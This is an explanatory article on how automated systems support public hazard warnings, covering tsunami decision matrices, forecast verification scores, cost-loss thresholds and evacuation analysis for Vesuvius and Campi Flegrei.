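# Automated decision support for public hazard warnings: how rule-based, pattern-matching and self-learning systems work, when they are reliable and where they fail

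## How a public hazard warning is made and which parts are automated

A public hazard warning is an official message telling people in a given area that a dangerous natural event, such as a tsunami, flood, storm or eruption, may reach them, usually with advice on what to do. Public authorities issue these warnings but rely on automated systems for much of the work. Computers collect the measurements and estimate the size of the danger, and in some places they also choose the warning level or send the warning out. How much has to be automated depends partly on the time available. Tiggeloven, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 324 papers in *The role of artificial intelligence for early warning systems*. They put the time between detection and impact at often only seconds for earthquakes, hours to days for floods and hurricanes, and weeks to months for droughts.

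In November 2026 the UN counted 136 countries, 70 per cent of the total, that report a multi-hazard warning system (one covering several dangers), 17 more than in March 2025, according to Global Issues' *From Japan to Rwanda, early warnings are saving lives* (2026). The count comes from the 2026 edition of *Global Status of Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems*, which the World Meteorological Organization, the UN's weather agency, produces with the UN's disaster risk office. *Analysis-Disaster warning systems race to keep pace with galloping climate risks* (Jessop, Aquino and Sharma, 2026) cites a draft UN report in which only 64 countries could do all four parts of the job: knowing the risks, detecting and forecasting hazards, spreading the warning, and preparing people to respond. Thirty-eight had fully operational cell broadcast, which sends a message to every phone within range of a mast.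 Of people surveyed in 2025 who had lived through a disaster in the previous five years, 80 per cent had received at least one warning, but in Central and Western Africa only 47 per cent had. Disaster mortality is 6.1 times lower in countries with more complete systems, but warnings do not explain the whole difference, because the gaps in coverage are widest in the least developed countries and those in conflict. None of these figures measures how far the systems are automated.

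### From sensor to siren

In July 2025 an earthquake of magnitude 8.8 struck off Kamchatka, in the far east of Russia. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center, a US centre that serves countries around the ocean, issued its first threat messages within 10 minutes. Japan evacuated about 1.9 million people. Global Issues reported that more than 2,300 people in Ecuador's Galápagos Islands left high-risk areas hours before waves of about 1.3 metres reached the shore. Several organisations have to act in turn to warn and evacuate people, and *Tsunami Watch Operations* (2025), from the UN's oceanographic commission, IOC-UNESCO, describes their roles. IOC-UNESCO coordinates the four regional tsunami warning systems.

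The first evidence of a possible tsunami is the earthquake's shaking, because seismic waves travel much faster than a tsunami. Warning centres receive the signals from seismometer networks run by many countries and institutes. Software monitors these signals around the clock and alerts the analysts on duty when the signals meet preset criteria. The analysts then work out the earthquake's location, depth and magnitude themselves. For a large earthquake, this usually happens within one to several minutes of the rupture. Gauges on the coast and in the deep ocean later confirm whether there is a tsunami.

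A tsunami service provider, a centre that one country hosts on behalf of its region, produces the forecast. Under IOC-UNESCO targets, these centres should send their first message within 10 minutes of the earthquake and their first quantitative forecast within 20 minutes. The target for wave height is accuracy within a factor of two, so a forecast of one metre meets the target if gauges then measure between half a metre and two metres.

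Tsunami service providers only give advice. Each country's national tsunami warning centre decides whether to warn the public, and it may follow the advice, rely on its own analysis or combine the two. The providers' public messages include a disclaimer that national authorities may assess the threat level differently. *The tsunami service providers*, a web page of Italy's National Institute of Geophysics and Volcanology (INGV), has a legal notice that leaves the duty to inform citizens with the responsible national organisations. A national centre should issue its warning within 10 minutes of the earthquake if the threat is local, but the service provider is also allowed 10 minutes for its first message, so a country close to the source that waits for advice may have no time left to use it.

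Each country names a focal point that can receive tsunami information at any hour. According to IOC-UNESCO, the focal point either is the emergency authority or has to notify it. The warning then goes out by siren, loudspeaker, television, radio and phone. Leaving the beach is up to the public and the local officials who have planned the routes. On the nearest coasts, people may need to leave before any centre has finished its work, so communities there learn to treat long, strong shaking or a retreating sea as the warning.

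Other bodies are responsible for warning of other hazards, but the process is much the same and can fail at any step, including the first. In August 2026 a glacier collapse in Nepal sent a torrent down a valley that already had a monsoon flood warning system. Jessop and colleagues reported that many people were swept away before they could transmit the data that would have triggered a warning. People further up the valley phoned the headmaster Rajendra Dawadi, who evacuated 900 pupils without any official alert.

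Forecasting a hazard and deciding how to respond are easily confused. A tsunami forecast estimates how high the water may get, where and when, while the decision about what people should do also depends on considerations such as the cost of emptying a port unnecessarily or the danger of leaving people on a full beach. Different offices handle the two steps for tsunamis, but the separation is incomplete. IOC-UNESCO notes that in the first minutes, forecasting methods generally lean towards overestimating the hazard, to be safe. This already involves a judgement about which mistake is worse, and a national official who receives only the finished forecast cannot easily tell how much of the estimate reflects caution rather than physics.

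### Three kinds of system

A rule-based system applies conditions that people have written down. The simplest tsunami rules are look-up tables with a couple of rows. In most of the Pacific, service providers issue messages for an undersea or coastal earthquake of magnitude 6.5 or more, and a threat message for a shallow one of magnitude 7.1 or more. National centres use fuller tables, known as decision matrices, that also include depth and distance to the coast. Such rules are quick to apply, and anyone can check them by hand. They do not need a computer. In a hillside suburb of Lima, more than 60 volunteers measure rainfall, some with homemade gauges. One of them, Raquel Izarra, described to Jessop and colleagues a working rule that several days of sustained rain mean the ravine above will give way and the warnings should start.

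Such a rule does not account for the quality of its input. IOC-UNESCO's accuracy target for magnitude is 0.3 units, judged against the US Geological Survey's figure at least a month later. An earthquake of true magnitude 7.2 could therefore be estimated at 7.0, which is within the target but below the threshold for a threat message. The duty analyst may know that the estimate is uncertain, but the table has no column for uncertainty. A rule that turns one best estimate into one alert level is called deterministic, and the central question about automated warnings is how much ignoring uncertainty worsens them.

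A pattern-matching system compares current readings with a stored library and uses the closest match. Modelling tsunami waves as they move into shallow water is slow, so warning centres run the models in advance for a wide range of hypothetical earthquakes and store the results. When a real earthquake happens, the software finds the scenario with the most similar location, depth and magnitude and retrieves its wave heights. A library can also contain a single event. After the Hunga Tonga–Hunga Ha'apai volcano produced a Pacific-wide tsunami in January 2022, the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center prepared to use the records of that event if it happened again. If the gauge at Nuku'alofa in Tonga, or a deep-ocean gauge nearby, shows a new wave from the volcano, the centre can scale the heights observed around the Pacific in 2022 up or down to fit. This is a sensible stopgap for a source that produces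 no large earthquake to trigger the usual procedure, but its accuracy depends on how closely the next eruption resembles the one in 2022.

A self-learning system sets its internal parameters by training on data. For example, the developers of a flood model for a single river give it years of rainfall and river flow records, and for each day in the records the model estimates the flow to come. A training procedure compares the estimates with the measured flow, adjusts thousands of parameters to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Tiggeloven and colleagues found that flood researchers commonly use long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, a type of neural network that retains information over long intervals. This suits rivers because a storm does more harm when earlier rain has soaked the ground. These models are called "self-learning" because of how they are built. Once in service,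 most do not change until someone retrains them.

These three kinds are not strictly separate. The scenarios in a tsunami library come from physical models, which solve equations for the motion of water and belong to none of the three. Someone also has to write the rule that decides which stored scenario is closest. People usually choose a threshold like 7.1 by looking at past earthquakes, which is a kind of training by hand.

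Working systems also combine different kinds of automation. A trained model may forecast that a river will reach 4.8 metres tomorrow, and a fixed rule may then call for a red alert at 5 metres and an orange one below that. The model may also supply a range, such as 4.2 to 5.6 metres. If the rule uses only the central estimate, the information about uncertainty is lost, and the result is a yes or no, just as it would be with a magnitude table. A better forecast does not fix this unless someone also changes the rule, for instance so that it acts on the chance of the river passing 5 metres.

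Research on learned models has mostly dealt with the steps before a warning is sent. Of the papers that Tiggeloven and colleagues reviewed, 55 per cent dealt with knowledge of risks and 38 per cent with monitoring and forecasting, against 6 per cent for communication and 1 per cent for response. About 79 per cent of the study sites were research cases, and the other 21 per cent had a prototype or a working system. *Artificial intelligence for communications* (2025), a report from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, also includes no use cases that cover sending the warning or guiding the response. These counts of studies and projects don't measure practical importance, since one model in use at a large agency can matter more than many papers.

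### How far the machine goes

How much authority an automated system has is a separate question from how it reaches its results. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gave engineers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and to what extent. It divides the work into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and lets designers set the degree of automation separately for each. The underlying scale has ten steps, from a person doing everything to the computer acting without consulting anyone. At one step in between, the computer acts unless a person objects in time. A tsunami centre needs separate settings because it gathers seismic data almost entirely by machine but leaves the choice of action to people.

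Three levels of automation are enough to describe public warnings. A system can inform an official by showing a measurement or forecast. It can recommend an alert level, which the official then approves or changes. Or it can issue the warning without human approval.

Any of the three kinds of system can sit at any of these levels. A float in a mountain stream, for example, could be wired to a siren in the village below, which sounds when the water lifts the float past a mark. This very simple rule has full authority to issue a warning. Such a system is built to save time. Paola Moschella, a glacier researcher in Peru, told Jessop and colleagues that people have only 15 to 20 minutes to get out once a debris flow begins. A large neural network trained on decades of weather data is far more advanced, but it might have no authority if its forecast only appears on one of six screens in a forecasting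 office, where the duty forecaster can ignore it.

Letting that network trigger sirens directly, rather than only display forecasts on a screen, would require a new connection and permission but no change to the model. Its errors would be far more serious, since a bad forecast on a screen wastes a few minutes of an expert's time, but the same forecast can cause a town to evacuate if it sets off a siren. A message can also gain authority unintentionally as it passes along the warning chain. A service provider may send a message as advice, but if a national centre automatically forwards every such message, that advice becomes a public warning.

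The middle level is the hardest to define. An official with two minutes to decide and no independent data may approve whatever appears, so a system that is only meant to recommend warnings in effect issues them. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with machines, agreed with their colleague Kaber that models like this scale may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The scale is still useful for stating who has the formal power to warn, but it is a poor guide to what a tired duty officer will do.

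### Hits, missed events and false alarms

Judging any of these systems requires comparing its warnings with what happened. The table gives invented figures for a river town over ten years, with one decision a day on whether to warn.

| | Damaging flood | No damaging flood | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 8 (hits) | 12 (false alarms) | 20 |
| No warning | 2 (missed events) | 3,628 | 3,630 |
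| Total days | 10 | 3,640 | 3,650 |

A hit is a warning that was followed by the event. A missed event is a damaging flood with no warning, or with one at too low a level. The detection rate is the share of events that had a proper warning, here 8 out of 10, or 80 per cent. The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that no flood followed, here 12 out of 20, or 60 per cent. It is easy to confuse with the false alarm rate, and a developer and a critic can each correctly quote a different one of the two for the same system. The false alarm rate divides the same 12 false alarms by all 3,640 days without a flood, which gives 0.3 per cent.

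Accuracy, the share of all days on which the system was correct, is close to useless here because floods are rare and nearly all the days counted are quiet ones. The town's system was right on 3,636 days of 3,650, or 99.6 per cent. A system that never warned would have been right on 3,640 days, or 99.7 per cent, while missing every flood.

The false alarm ratio also rises when floods are rarer, even if the system is just as skilful. If the same system were used in a town with one damaging flood in ten years instead of ten, and its detection rate and false alarm rate stayed the same, it would still give about 12 false alarms but at most one hit. The false alarm ratio would rise from 60 to about 94 per cent. Comparing two agencies by this ratio alone can therefore make the one with fewer floods look less skilful than it is.

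All these scores depend on the threshold for counting something as an event. In the Pacific, the minimum threat level for a tsunami is a wave amplitude of 30 centimetres. By that standard, a warning is a false alarm even if a tsunami with an amplitude of 25 centimetres follows.

Forecasts that come as probabilities must also be tested for calibration, which is the agreement between the stated chances and how often the event happens. Suppose a model gave a 20 per cent chance of flooding on each of 50 days. If floods came on about 10 of them, the model is well calibrated at that level; if they came on only 2, its forecasts were too high. A useful forecast must also give higher chances before floods than on other days. In the town above, a model that gave the long-run average of 0.27 per cent every day would be well calibrated but no help in deciding when to warn. Calibration cannot be tested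 for a deterministic rule, because the rule does not produce probabilities. On a coast that has a dangerous tsunami once in a generation, collecting 50 comparable cases would take longer than any warning centre has existed, so researchers use past and simulated earthquakes instead.

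## What decision theory says about when to warn

Counts of hits, missed events and false alarms show how often a system made each kind of mistake, but an authority also has to consider how much harm each kind does. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, combines the two. Its simplest model of a warning has two costs, and meteorologists have used it since the 1920s to work out what a forecast is worth.

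### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that warning a town costs an amount C in closed shops, blocked roads and overtime for the emergency services. If a flood comes without a warning, the town suffers a loss L that a warning would have prevented. Let p be the probability of the flood. The town pays C for a warning whether or not the flood comes. Without a warning it pays L with probability p and otherwise nothing, which averages p × L over many such days. Warning is therefore cheaper when C is less than p × L, or

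p > C/L

The probability threshold is C/L. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, explain the same rule to users of European weather forecasts. They include human suffering in L, so someone has to put a number on it.

If a warning costs 1 unit (C) and a flood without a warning costs 20 (L), the town should warn when the chance of flooding is above 1/20, or 5 per cent. At a 3 per cent chance, the average loss without a warning is 0.6, less than the cost of warning, so the town does better not to warn. At 10 per cent, the average loss is 2, twice the cost of warning. Over 100 days with a 10 per cent chance, warning every time costs 100 units, while never warning costs about 200, because about ten floods occur at 20 units each.

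Following this rule produces many false alarms. When the chance is only just above 5 per cent, about 19 warnings in 20 are followed by no hazard, though the authority was still right to issue them. Each false alarm costs money. In 1986 Hawaii evacuated its coast for a tsunami that arrived when predicted but caused no flooding. Traffic jams and business closures cost the state an estimated A$63 million, according to Interaksyon's *Tsunami warnings are triggering mass evacuations across the Pacific*. At a 5 per cent chance of a dangerous wave, an evacuation at that cost is worth ordering only if it would prevent a loss of at least A$1.26 billion.

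### Two forecasts with the same median

The decision-theory rule needs a probability, which a deterministic rule does not use. For example, two tsunami forecasts for a beach where waves become dangerous at 50 cm could have the same median height but differ in how far the true height may lie from it. The median in both is 30 cm, so the wave is as likely to be higher than that as lower. We assume that the uncertainty is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the height follows a bell curve, and we call the standard deviation of that logarithm the spread.

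The logarithm of 50/30 is 0.51. With a spread of 0.3, the danger mark is 1.7 standard deviations above the median, and about 4 per cent of a bell curve lies beyond it. With a spread of 1.0, the mark is only half a standard deviation above the median, and about 30 per cent lies beyond it.

| | Spread 0.3 | Spread 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Median wave | 30 cm | 30 cm |
| Range with about a two-thirds chance | 22 to 40 cm | 11 to 82 cm |
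| Chance of passing 50 cm | 4.4% | 30% |
| Average loss without a warning (L = 20) | 0.9 | 6.1 |
| Cost of warning | 1 | 1 |
| Decision at a 5% threshold | No warning | Warning |

A rule that warns when the median passes 50 cm gives no warning in either case. This is narrowly correct for the precise forecast, but for the vague one the average loss is about five units each time. The rule also has an unstated probability threshold of 50 per cent. The true wave has even odds of exceeding the median, so the rule warns only when danger is more likely than not. That threshold suits an authority that considers a needless warning half as bad as a missed event, but few people would consider a needless tsunami warning half as bad as a missed tsunami.

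Lowering the trigger would help. With a spread of 0.3, the chance of passing 50 cm reaches 5 per cent when the median is 30.5 cm, so a rule that warns from 30.5 cm would give exactly the same warnings as the probability threshold. With a spread of 1.0, the equivalent trigger is 9.7 cm, so no single trigger suits both. Uncertainty therefore harms a deterministic rule mainly when it varies from one event to the next. If the instruments are always about equally good, a carefully chosen trigger may work almost as well as the probability threshold.

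Many warning centres instead multiply the forecast by a safety factor. Doubling the median in the example gives 60 cm, so the authority warns with either spread. But doubling also means the authority warns whenever the median reaches 25 cm. At that median, the chance of passing 50 cm is 1 per cent with the small spread and 24 per cent with the large one, so the same factor makes the authority extremely cautious when the forecast is good and much less cautious when it is poor.

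Weather forecasters have measured how much users gain from probabilities. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs both a single high-resolution forecast and an ensemble, a set of forecasts whose agreement or disagreement gives a probability. Palmer and Richardson compared the two for daily rainfall above 5 mm over Europe in the summer of 2014. For users with a low or a high C/L, the single forecast was no better than relying on the long-run frequency of rain. The ensemble was more valuable than the single forecast at every ratio. *ECONOMIC VALUE OF WEATHER FORECASTS*, from the US weather and ocean agency NOAA, reports that even a day ahead most users gain more from an ensemble, except those whose losses are between two and five times their costs. Those users have thresholds of 20 to 50 per cent, well above what a public authority would choose for a deadly hazard.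 Both comparisons used fairly common weather, however, so they do not show that the gain is equally large for disasters.

Self-learning systems do not provide this information automatically. Aardvark Weather, a learned model that turns raw observations into a forecast, gives a single value with no estimate of uncertainty. Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, added random variation inside the model and retrained it briefly to produce an ensemble. They scored both versions on unusually high and low weather values, using a scale on which 0 is no better than forecasting the long-run frequency and 1 is a perfect forecast. Ten days ahead, the single forecast had a value of at most 0.07 and the ensemble 0.32. The ECMWF's physics-based ensemble still gave better probabilities at every forecast range.

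### Separating the forecast from the decision

These examples lead to a safety argument against deterministic rules. Selva, Lorito and colleagues (2021) make it for tsunamis in *Probabilistic tsunami forecasting for early warning*. Any rule that turns a forecast into a decision to warn or not implies a probability threshold, even if its designers never worked one out. The right threshold depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed event, which tsunami science cannot determine. Forecasters who apply a safety factor make that judgement anyway, but the result looks like a scientific estimate.

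Such a forecast is also hard to correct from experience, because a single height gives no probability to compare with outcomes. A centre can still check whether its heights are too high on average, but the excess could be an error or deliberate caution. Roulston and Smith (2004) reach much the same conclusion about weather forecasts in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, arguing that forecasters who issue a plain yes or no make hidden assumptions about their users' costs and tolerance for false alarms.

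Under the proposed remedy, scientists would only estimate the probability of each wave height. The authorities would decide in advance what probability triggers each action, and software would apply those thresholds during the emergency. Selva and colleagues compare this to earthquake-resistant building, where seismologists estimate the chance of different levels of shaking over a period such as 50 years, and governments decide how likely shaking must be for the building code to guard against it.

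An authority can also state its warning threshold as a percentile. The 95th percentile of a forecast is the height that the wave has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding, so warning when that height passes 50 cm is the same as using a 5 per cent threshold. In the example, the 95th percentile is 49 cm for the precise forecast and 155 cm for the vague one. The same forecast can also guide several decisions. If automatically stopping a gas pipeline cost 0.2 units and prevented the same loss of 20, it would make sense at a probability of 1 per cent, well below the threshold for evacuation.

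Selva, Lorito and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Tsunami Forecasting (PTF) for Tsunami Early Warning operations*, add that setting rules in advance lets others trace and justify decisions afterwards. Their method, PTF, applies the division by weighting thousands of possible earthquake sources. The division is not quite complete, because scientists still choose which sources to include and which wave heights to report. But those choices affect a probability that anyone can later compare with what happened.

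### When to evacuate around Vesuvius

The most detailed worked case is for volcanoes. *Probabilistic eruption forecasting and the call for an evacuation* (Marzocchi and Woo, 2007) notes that a few individuals usually make the evacuation decision subjectively, with little quantitative support, and proposes combining a computed eruption probability with a cost-benefit analysis. *Principles of volcanic risk metrics* (Marzocchi and Woo, 2009) works through the figures for Mount Vesuvius, near Naples.

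Evacuating N people costs N × R, where R is the economic loss per person. If the volcano erupts, a share E of those people owe their lives to the evacuation. With V as the value of saving one life, the benefit is E × N × V. The number of people cancels out, which leaves a formula from Woo (2008), in *Probabilistic criteria for volcano evacuation decisions*:

C/L = R / (V × E)

Marzocchi and Woo put R at about 8,000 euros for three months away from home, based on Italian income per head. They inferred V from VesuVia, a programme that offered families 30,000 euros, or about 8,600 euros per person, to move out of the red zone, the area that the emergency plan would evacuate. A resident's chance of eventually dying in an eruption is about 1 per cent, based on three large eruptions in 2,000 years, 40 remaining years of life and a 15 per cent chance of being in the path of a pyroclastic flow, a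 fast current of hot gas and ash. Paying 8,600 euros to remove that risk implies a value of 860,000 euros per life, which they rounded down to 800,000, so R/V is 0.01. They took E as 0.1 because simulated flows covered 10 to 20 per cent of the surroundings. These values give a threshold of 10 per cent.

Many scientists would wait for more certainty than that. In two evacuation exercises, near Naples and Auckland, some volcanologists tended to call for an evacuation only when the probability was reasonably high. Marzocchi and Woo argue that waiting protects volcanologists from blame for a false alarm more than it protects residents. At Tungurahua in Ecuador in 1999, volcanologists instead risked a false alarm by giving an early alert, which led to a temporary evacuation and lost them some credibility.

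Campi Flegrei, another volcano near Naples, has no single summit, and its next vent could open in many places. Marzocchi and Woo therefore divided the area into cells of one square kilometre and calculated the chance that a pyroclastic flow would reach each one within a month. A flow would kill almost everyone in a cell it reached, so E is about 1 and the threshold falls to 1 per cent. At Vesuvius, the threshold is 10 per cent and an eruption would kill about one resident in ten, so both thresholds correspond to about a 1 per cent chance of death for the person who has to leave. For the volcanic field under Auckland, *Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support* uses a similar threshold of 0.83 per cent.

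The same arithmetic applies to the size of the evacuation zone. Some volcanologists wanted the Vesuvius plan to cover a rarer, larger eruption that would also threaten an outer zone. About one in ten of the eruptions considered in the plan would be that large. If leaving would save fewer than 10 per cent of the people in the outer zone, the probability threshold for evacuating it is above 10 per cent. Evacuating it would then not be justified even if an eruption were certain, because the chance of a large one would still be only about 10 per cent. Marzocchi and Woo thought this supported the existing plan.

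The thresholds depend heavily on rough inputs. Doubling either V or E in the red zone halves the zone's threshold to 5 per cent, and the paper describes many of its parameters as provisional. Its more lasting contribution is probably to show which numbers the authorities would need to agree on.

After the danger passes the threshold, officials may still want to wait for the next bulletin. Marzocchi and Woo weigh the chance that the danger will recede, which would save the cost of a needless evacuation, against the number of people who would no longer get out in time if officials waited. If the danger is as likely to rise as to fall and C/L is 10 per cent, the authority should evacuate at once when waiting would leave more than another 10 per cent of the population behind. Around Naples, where traffic could easily jam, they expected that evacuating immediately would usually be better.

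### False alarms and later compliance

The cost-loss rule treats each warning as if it were the only one, but people who have evacuated for a false alarm may be slower to leave next time. Woo (2018), in *Risk-informed tsunami warnings*, weighs the aim of allowing no tsunami deaths against the fall in compliance that follows false alerts. The procedure starts with the probability that an earthquake has caused a tsunami, estimated from historical records and traces of older events in the ground. A Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities that a computer updates as evidence arrives, then revises this figure using the depth of the earthquake, sea-level gauges or sightings of flooding. The authority might order an evacuation once the probability reaches a critical threshold, using a decision process that allows for declining compliance. *Bayesian Belief Network for Tsunami Warning Decision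 Support* (2009) had already described such a network.

Extending the earlier example shows why the threshold rises. Suppose each false alarm makes 5 per cent of people ignore the next warning that matters. If a full response to that warning would prevent a loss of 20, the false alarm has a hidden cost K of 1, on top of the ordinary cost of warning. A warning now costs C + K × (1 − p), since the hidden cost arises only when the event does not come. Warning is worthwhile when this is less than p × L, so the new threshold is (C + K)/(L + K), which is 2/21, or about 9.5 per cent. The vague forecast with its 30 per cent chance still leads to a warning, but a day with a 7 per cent chance no longer does.

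Roulston and Smith modelled a much stronger effect. In their simplest version, the share of people who act equals the warning threshold, so an authority that warns at 5 per cent gets a response from only 5 per cent of the public. They also assumed that all forecast probabilities are equally common. The best threshold is then 1 divided by the square root of 3, about 58 per cent, when C is small relative to L. Putting C = 1 and L = 20 into their formula also gives 58 per cent. On these assumptions, raising the threshold from 5 to 58 per cent cuts the average cost per forecast by about a third, from about 9.5 units to 6.4. If everyone complied, the cost would be slightly under 1 unit with the original 5 per cent threshold.

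No real hazard has such an even spread of probabilities, so Roulston and Smith also tried rarer events and users more tolerant of false alarms. With a C/L of 1 per cent and moderately tolerant users, the best threshold was about 30 per cent, and using it cut the expected cost by more than half. Their results for rare events and intolerant users are more relevant to tsunamis. In that case the best threshold was higher still, but using it cut the expected cost by less than 5 per cent, because forecast probabilities are hardly ever high enough to persuade such users to act.

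In this model, the threshold rises because false alarms reduce compliance. If 30 per cent of people stayed at home whatever the authority did, the cost and benefit of warning would both fall by 30 per cent and the threshold would not change. Marzocchi and Woo, by contrast, found that resistance raises the threshold, because their formula counts the cost for the whole population even when some people stay. Which approach is right depends on whether schools and shops still close when only some people obey the order.

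False alarms may also reduce people's response to later warnings less than the models assume. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarms and Near Misses*, advises that people who understand why a false alarm happened will usually respond to the next warning as readily as before. An authority that explains its false alarms might therefore be able to keep a lower warning threshold.

### The attitude to risk inside a recommendation

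Even with agreed costs, two authorities may reasonably choose different thresholds. The cost-loss rule assumes that a certain loss of 1 is exactly as bad as a 5 per cent chance of losing 20. A cautious authority may prefer the certain loss. Economists express this with a utility function, a formula for how much each outcome matters, whose curvature measures the aversion to risk. If aversion is constant at 0.05 per unit of loss, the threshold for C = 1 and L = 20 falls from 5 to about 3 per cent. (It is the ratio of e^0.05 − 1 to e^1 − 1.)

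Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Alignment of AI Systems' Risk Attitudes, and Four Real-Life Examples*, applies this to automated advice. Paté-Cornell argues that information should be neutral but a decision cannot be, so any system that recommends a decision incorporates some attitude to risk. That attitude may not match the user's, because the designers may not know who the user will be, or because the system reflects what other people decided in different circumstances. In one of the examples, an AI system recommended a surgical test to a patient after an unclear mammogram and a negative biopsy. The patient was less averse to the risk of a missed cancer than the system's recommendation implied, and declined the test.

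The argument applies closely to warnings, although none of the four examples is a hazard warning and the article does not test the argument. A system that reports a 7 per cent chance of a hazard leaves the official to decide whether that is high enough to warn, but a recommendation to issue a red alert already includes that judgement. A model trained on a warning centre's past decisions would reproduce that centre's caution as well as its skill, even when used in another country. An official can at least find and change the trigger in a written rule. Paté-Cornell proposes giving users of AI systems access to the setting that represents the attitude to risk, which is difficult if that attitude is spread across millions of trained parameters.

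Training can also introduce an unintended preference. Developers commonly train weather models to minimise the average squared error, and *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) points out that this rewards overall skill at the expense of rare events. Olivetti, Messori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing The Real-World Economic Value of Weather Forecast*, compared the ECMWF's physics-based and learned forecasts, allowing for the trust that users lose after repeated false alarms. In some southern European cities, the physics-based model caught more events and was better for users with cheap protection, while the learned model gave fewer false alarms and was better for users with expensive protection. Choosing between the two models therefore partly means choosing a warning threshold.

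### Objections and replies

A fair objection is that nobody knows the probabilities well enough. Large tsunamis are rare, and *Warning and prevention based on estimates with large uncertainties* (Tinti, Armigliato and colleagues, 2013) notes that the historical record for a given coast may be too short to contain many of them, and that little data is available in the first minutes after an earthquake. Learned models also have few extremes to learn from. In tests of rain, wind and pressure patterns, *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) found that the models gave little if any value to users with a C/L below 1 per cent. Thresholds for the deadliest hazards are in about that range.

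A deterministic rule is also limited by this ignorance, because whoever wrote it had to choose a trigger from the same short record. A rough probability is often good enough. If experts disagree over whether the chance is 15 or 40 per cent, an authority with a 5 per cent threshold should warn either way. But the objection still largely holds at very low thresholds. If experts give equal weight to 0.2 and 5 per cent, the average is 2.6 per cent, and the decision depends heavily on how they chose those weights.

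Many people also object to putting a price on lives, but choosing when to warn implies one even if nobody states it. In the Vesuvius formula, an official who waits for a 50 per cent chance of an eruption is acting as if a life were worth 160,000 euros, a fifth of the figure that Marzocchi and Woo used. An authority could instead choose the threshold directly. At a public event, Rodwell (2020), of the ECMWF, collected the probabilities at which participants would act, which were generally lower for leaving a campsite than for going to the beach. Asking a coastal community for its threshold would be harder, because few people have a feel for the difference between 1 and 3 per cent. Tinti and colleagues nevertheless regard the acceptable trade-off as a matter for both decision makers and the people under threat.

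Officials may have good reasons of their own for not naming a threshold. If they publish a figure of 5 per cent, they must stay silent at 4 per cent, and on average one in 25 of those silences will end in disaster. Without a stated threshold, they can lean towards whichever mistake is safer for them. In 2008, after needless evacuations in Sri Lanka and Bangladesh, a writer for LIRNEasia, a policy research group, warned that governments would overuse warnings because they were certain to be blamed for a missed tsunami. Marzocchi and Woo described the opposite pressure on volcanologists, who fear a false alarm more. Their answer to both pressures is a record that lets a later inquiry follow each step of the decision. This would help an official who kept to the rule, but only if the inquiry accepted the rule as reasonable, which no calculation can guarantee.

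The shortage of time is easier to deal with, because the authority chooses its warning threshold long before the earthquake. In the Mediterranean, the location and magnitude are typically available 3 to 8 minutes after the shaking starts, and Selva and colleagues needed less than 2 minutes more to compute the probabilities. The target for the first message is 10 to 15 minutes. A centre without that computing power could calculate the chance of a dangerous wave for each combination of magnitude and distance in advance, compare it with the threshold and print the results as a table, which officers could use as quickly as any other decision matrix. But the table would assume a typical uncertainty for each combination, so officers would get the same answer even when the magnitude was unusually uncertain.

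## What the fixed rules of warning centres contain

Tsunami centres already use printed tables, but theirs contain no probabilities. The Mediterranean and the north-east Atlantic each have one, called a decision matrix. *Applicability of the Decision Matrix of North Eastern Atlantic, Mediterranean and connected seas* (Tinti, Graziani and colleagues, 2012) reproduces both matrices as ICG/NEAMTWS, the region's intergovernmental tsunami group, proposed them in November 2010.

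### The Mediterranean decision matrix

The duty officer needs to know the earthquake's magnitude, depth and position relative to the coast. The Mediterranean matrix, which also applies to the Marmara and Black Seas, then gives an alert level for coasts at three distances from the source.

| Depth | Position | Magnitude | Coasts within 100 km | 100 to 400 km | Beyond 400 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
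| Under 100 km | At sea or up to 40 km inland | Above 5.5, up to 6.0 | Advisory | Information | Information |
| Under 100 km | At sea or up to 40 km inland | Above 6.0, up to 6.5 | Watch | Advisory | Information |
| Under 100 km | At sea or up to 100 km inland | Above 6.5, up to 7.0 | Watch | Watch | Advisory |
| Under 100 km | At sea or up to 100 km inland | Above 7.0 | Watch | Watch | Watch |
| 100 km or more | At sea or up to 100 km inland | Above 5.5 | Information | Information | Information |

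A watch, the highest level, means that the coast may flood. It is for waves above 0.5 metres or water that climbs more than 1 metre up the land. An advisory is for waves of 0.2 to 0.5 metres, which can cause strong currents, damage harbours and cover low beaches. An information message reports a large earthquake but no tsunami threat.

ICG/NEAMTWS's *Interim Operational Users Guide for the Tsunami Early Warning and Mitigation System* (2011) describes the procedure. An alarm alerts the staff to any earthquake above about magnitude 5.0. Ideally, they have their first estimates within 5 minutes. Looking up the row then takes almost none of the 10 to 15 minutes allowed for the first message. Once the sea-level gauge readings arrive, the centre usually cancels the alert, because most earthquakes large enough to cause a destructive tsunami do not cause one.

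Suppose a warning centre estimates that an earthquake of magnitude 6.5 has occurred 20 km deep and 30 km off a Mediterranean coast. A town 60 km from the source gets a watch, a port 250 km away gets an advisory, and an island 700 km away gets an information message. If the centre estimates the magnitude at 6.6 instead, the town still gets a watch, but the port now gets a watch too and the island gets an advisory. The port then has to prepare for flooding rather than strong currents, and the island has a tsunami alert instead of an information message.

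Each increase of 0.1 in magnitude represents about 40 per cent more energy released. From magnitude 6.1 to 6.5 the energy rises about fourfold, but the warning level for each coast does not change.

The other thresholds in the matrix can produce larger jumps in the alert level. For an earthquake 60 km inland, the matrix specifies no message at magnitude 6.5, but at 6.6 it specifies a watch for all coasts within 400 km and an advisory for the rest of the sea. An undersea earthquake of magnitude 7.5 leads to a watch on every coast if it is 99 km deep, but to no tsunami alert if it is 100 km deep.

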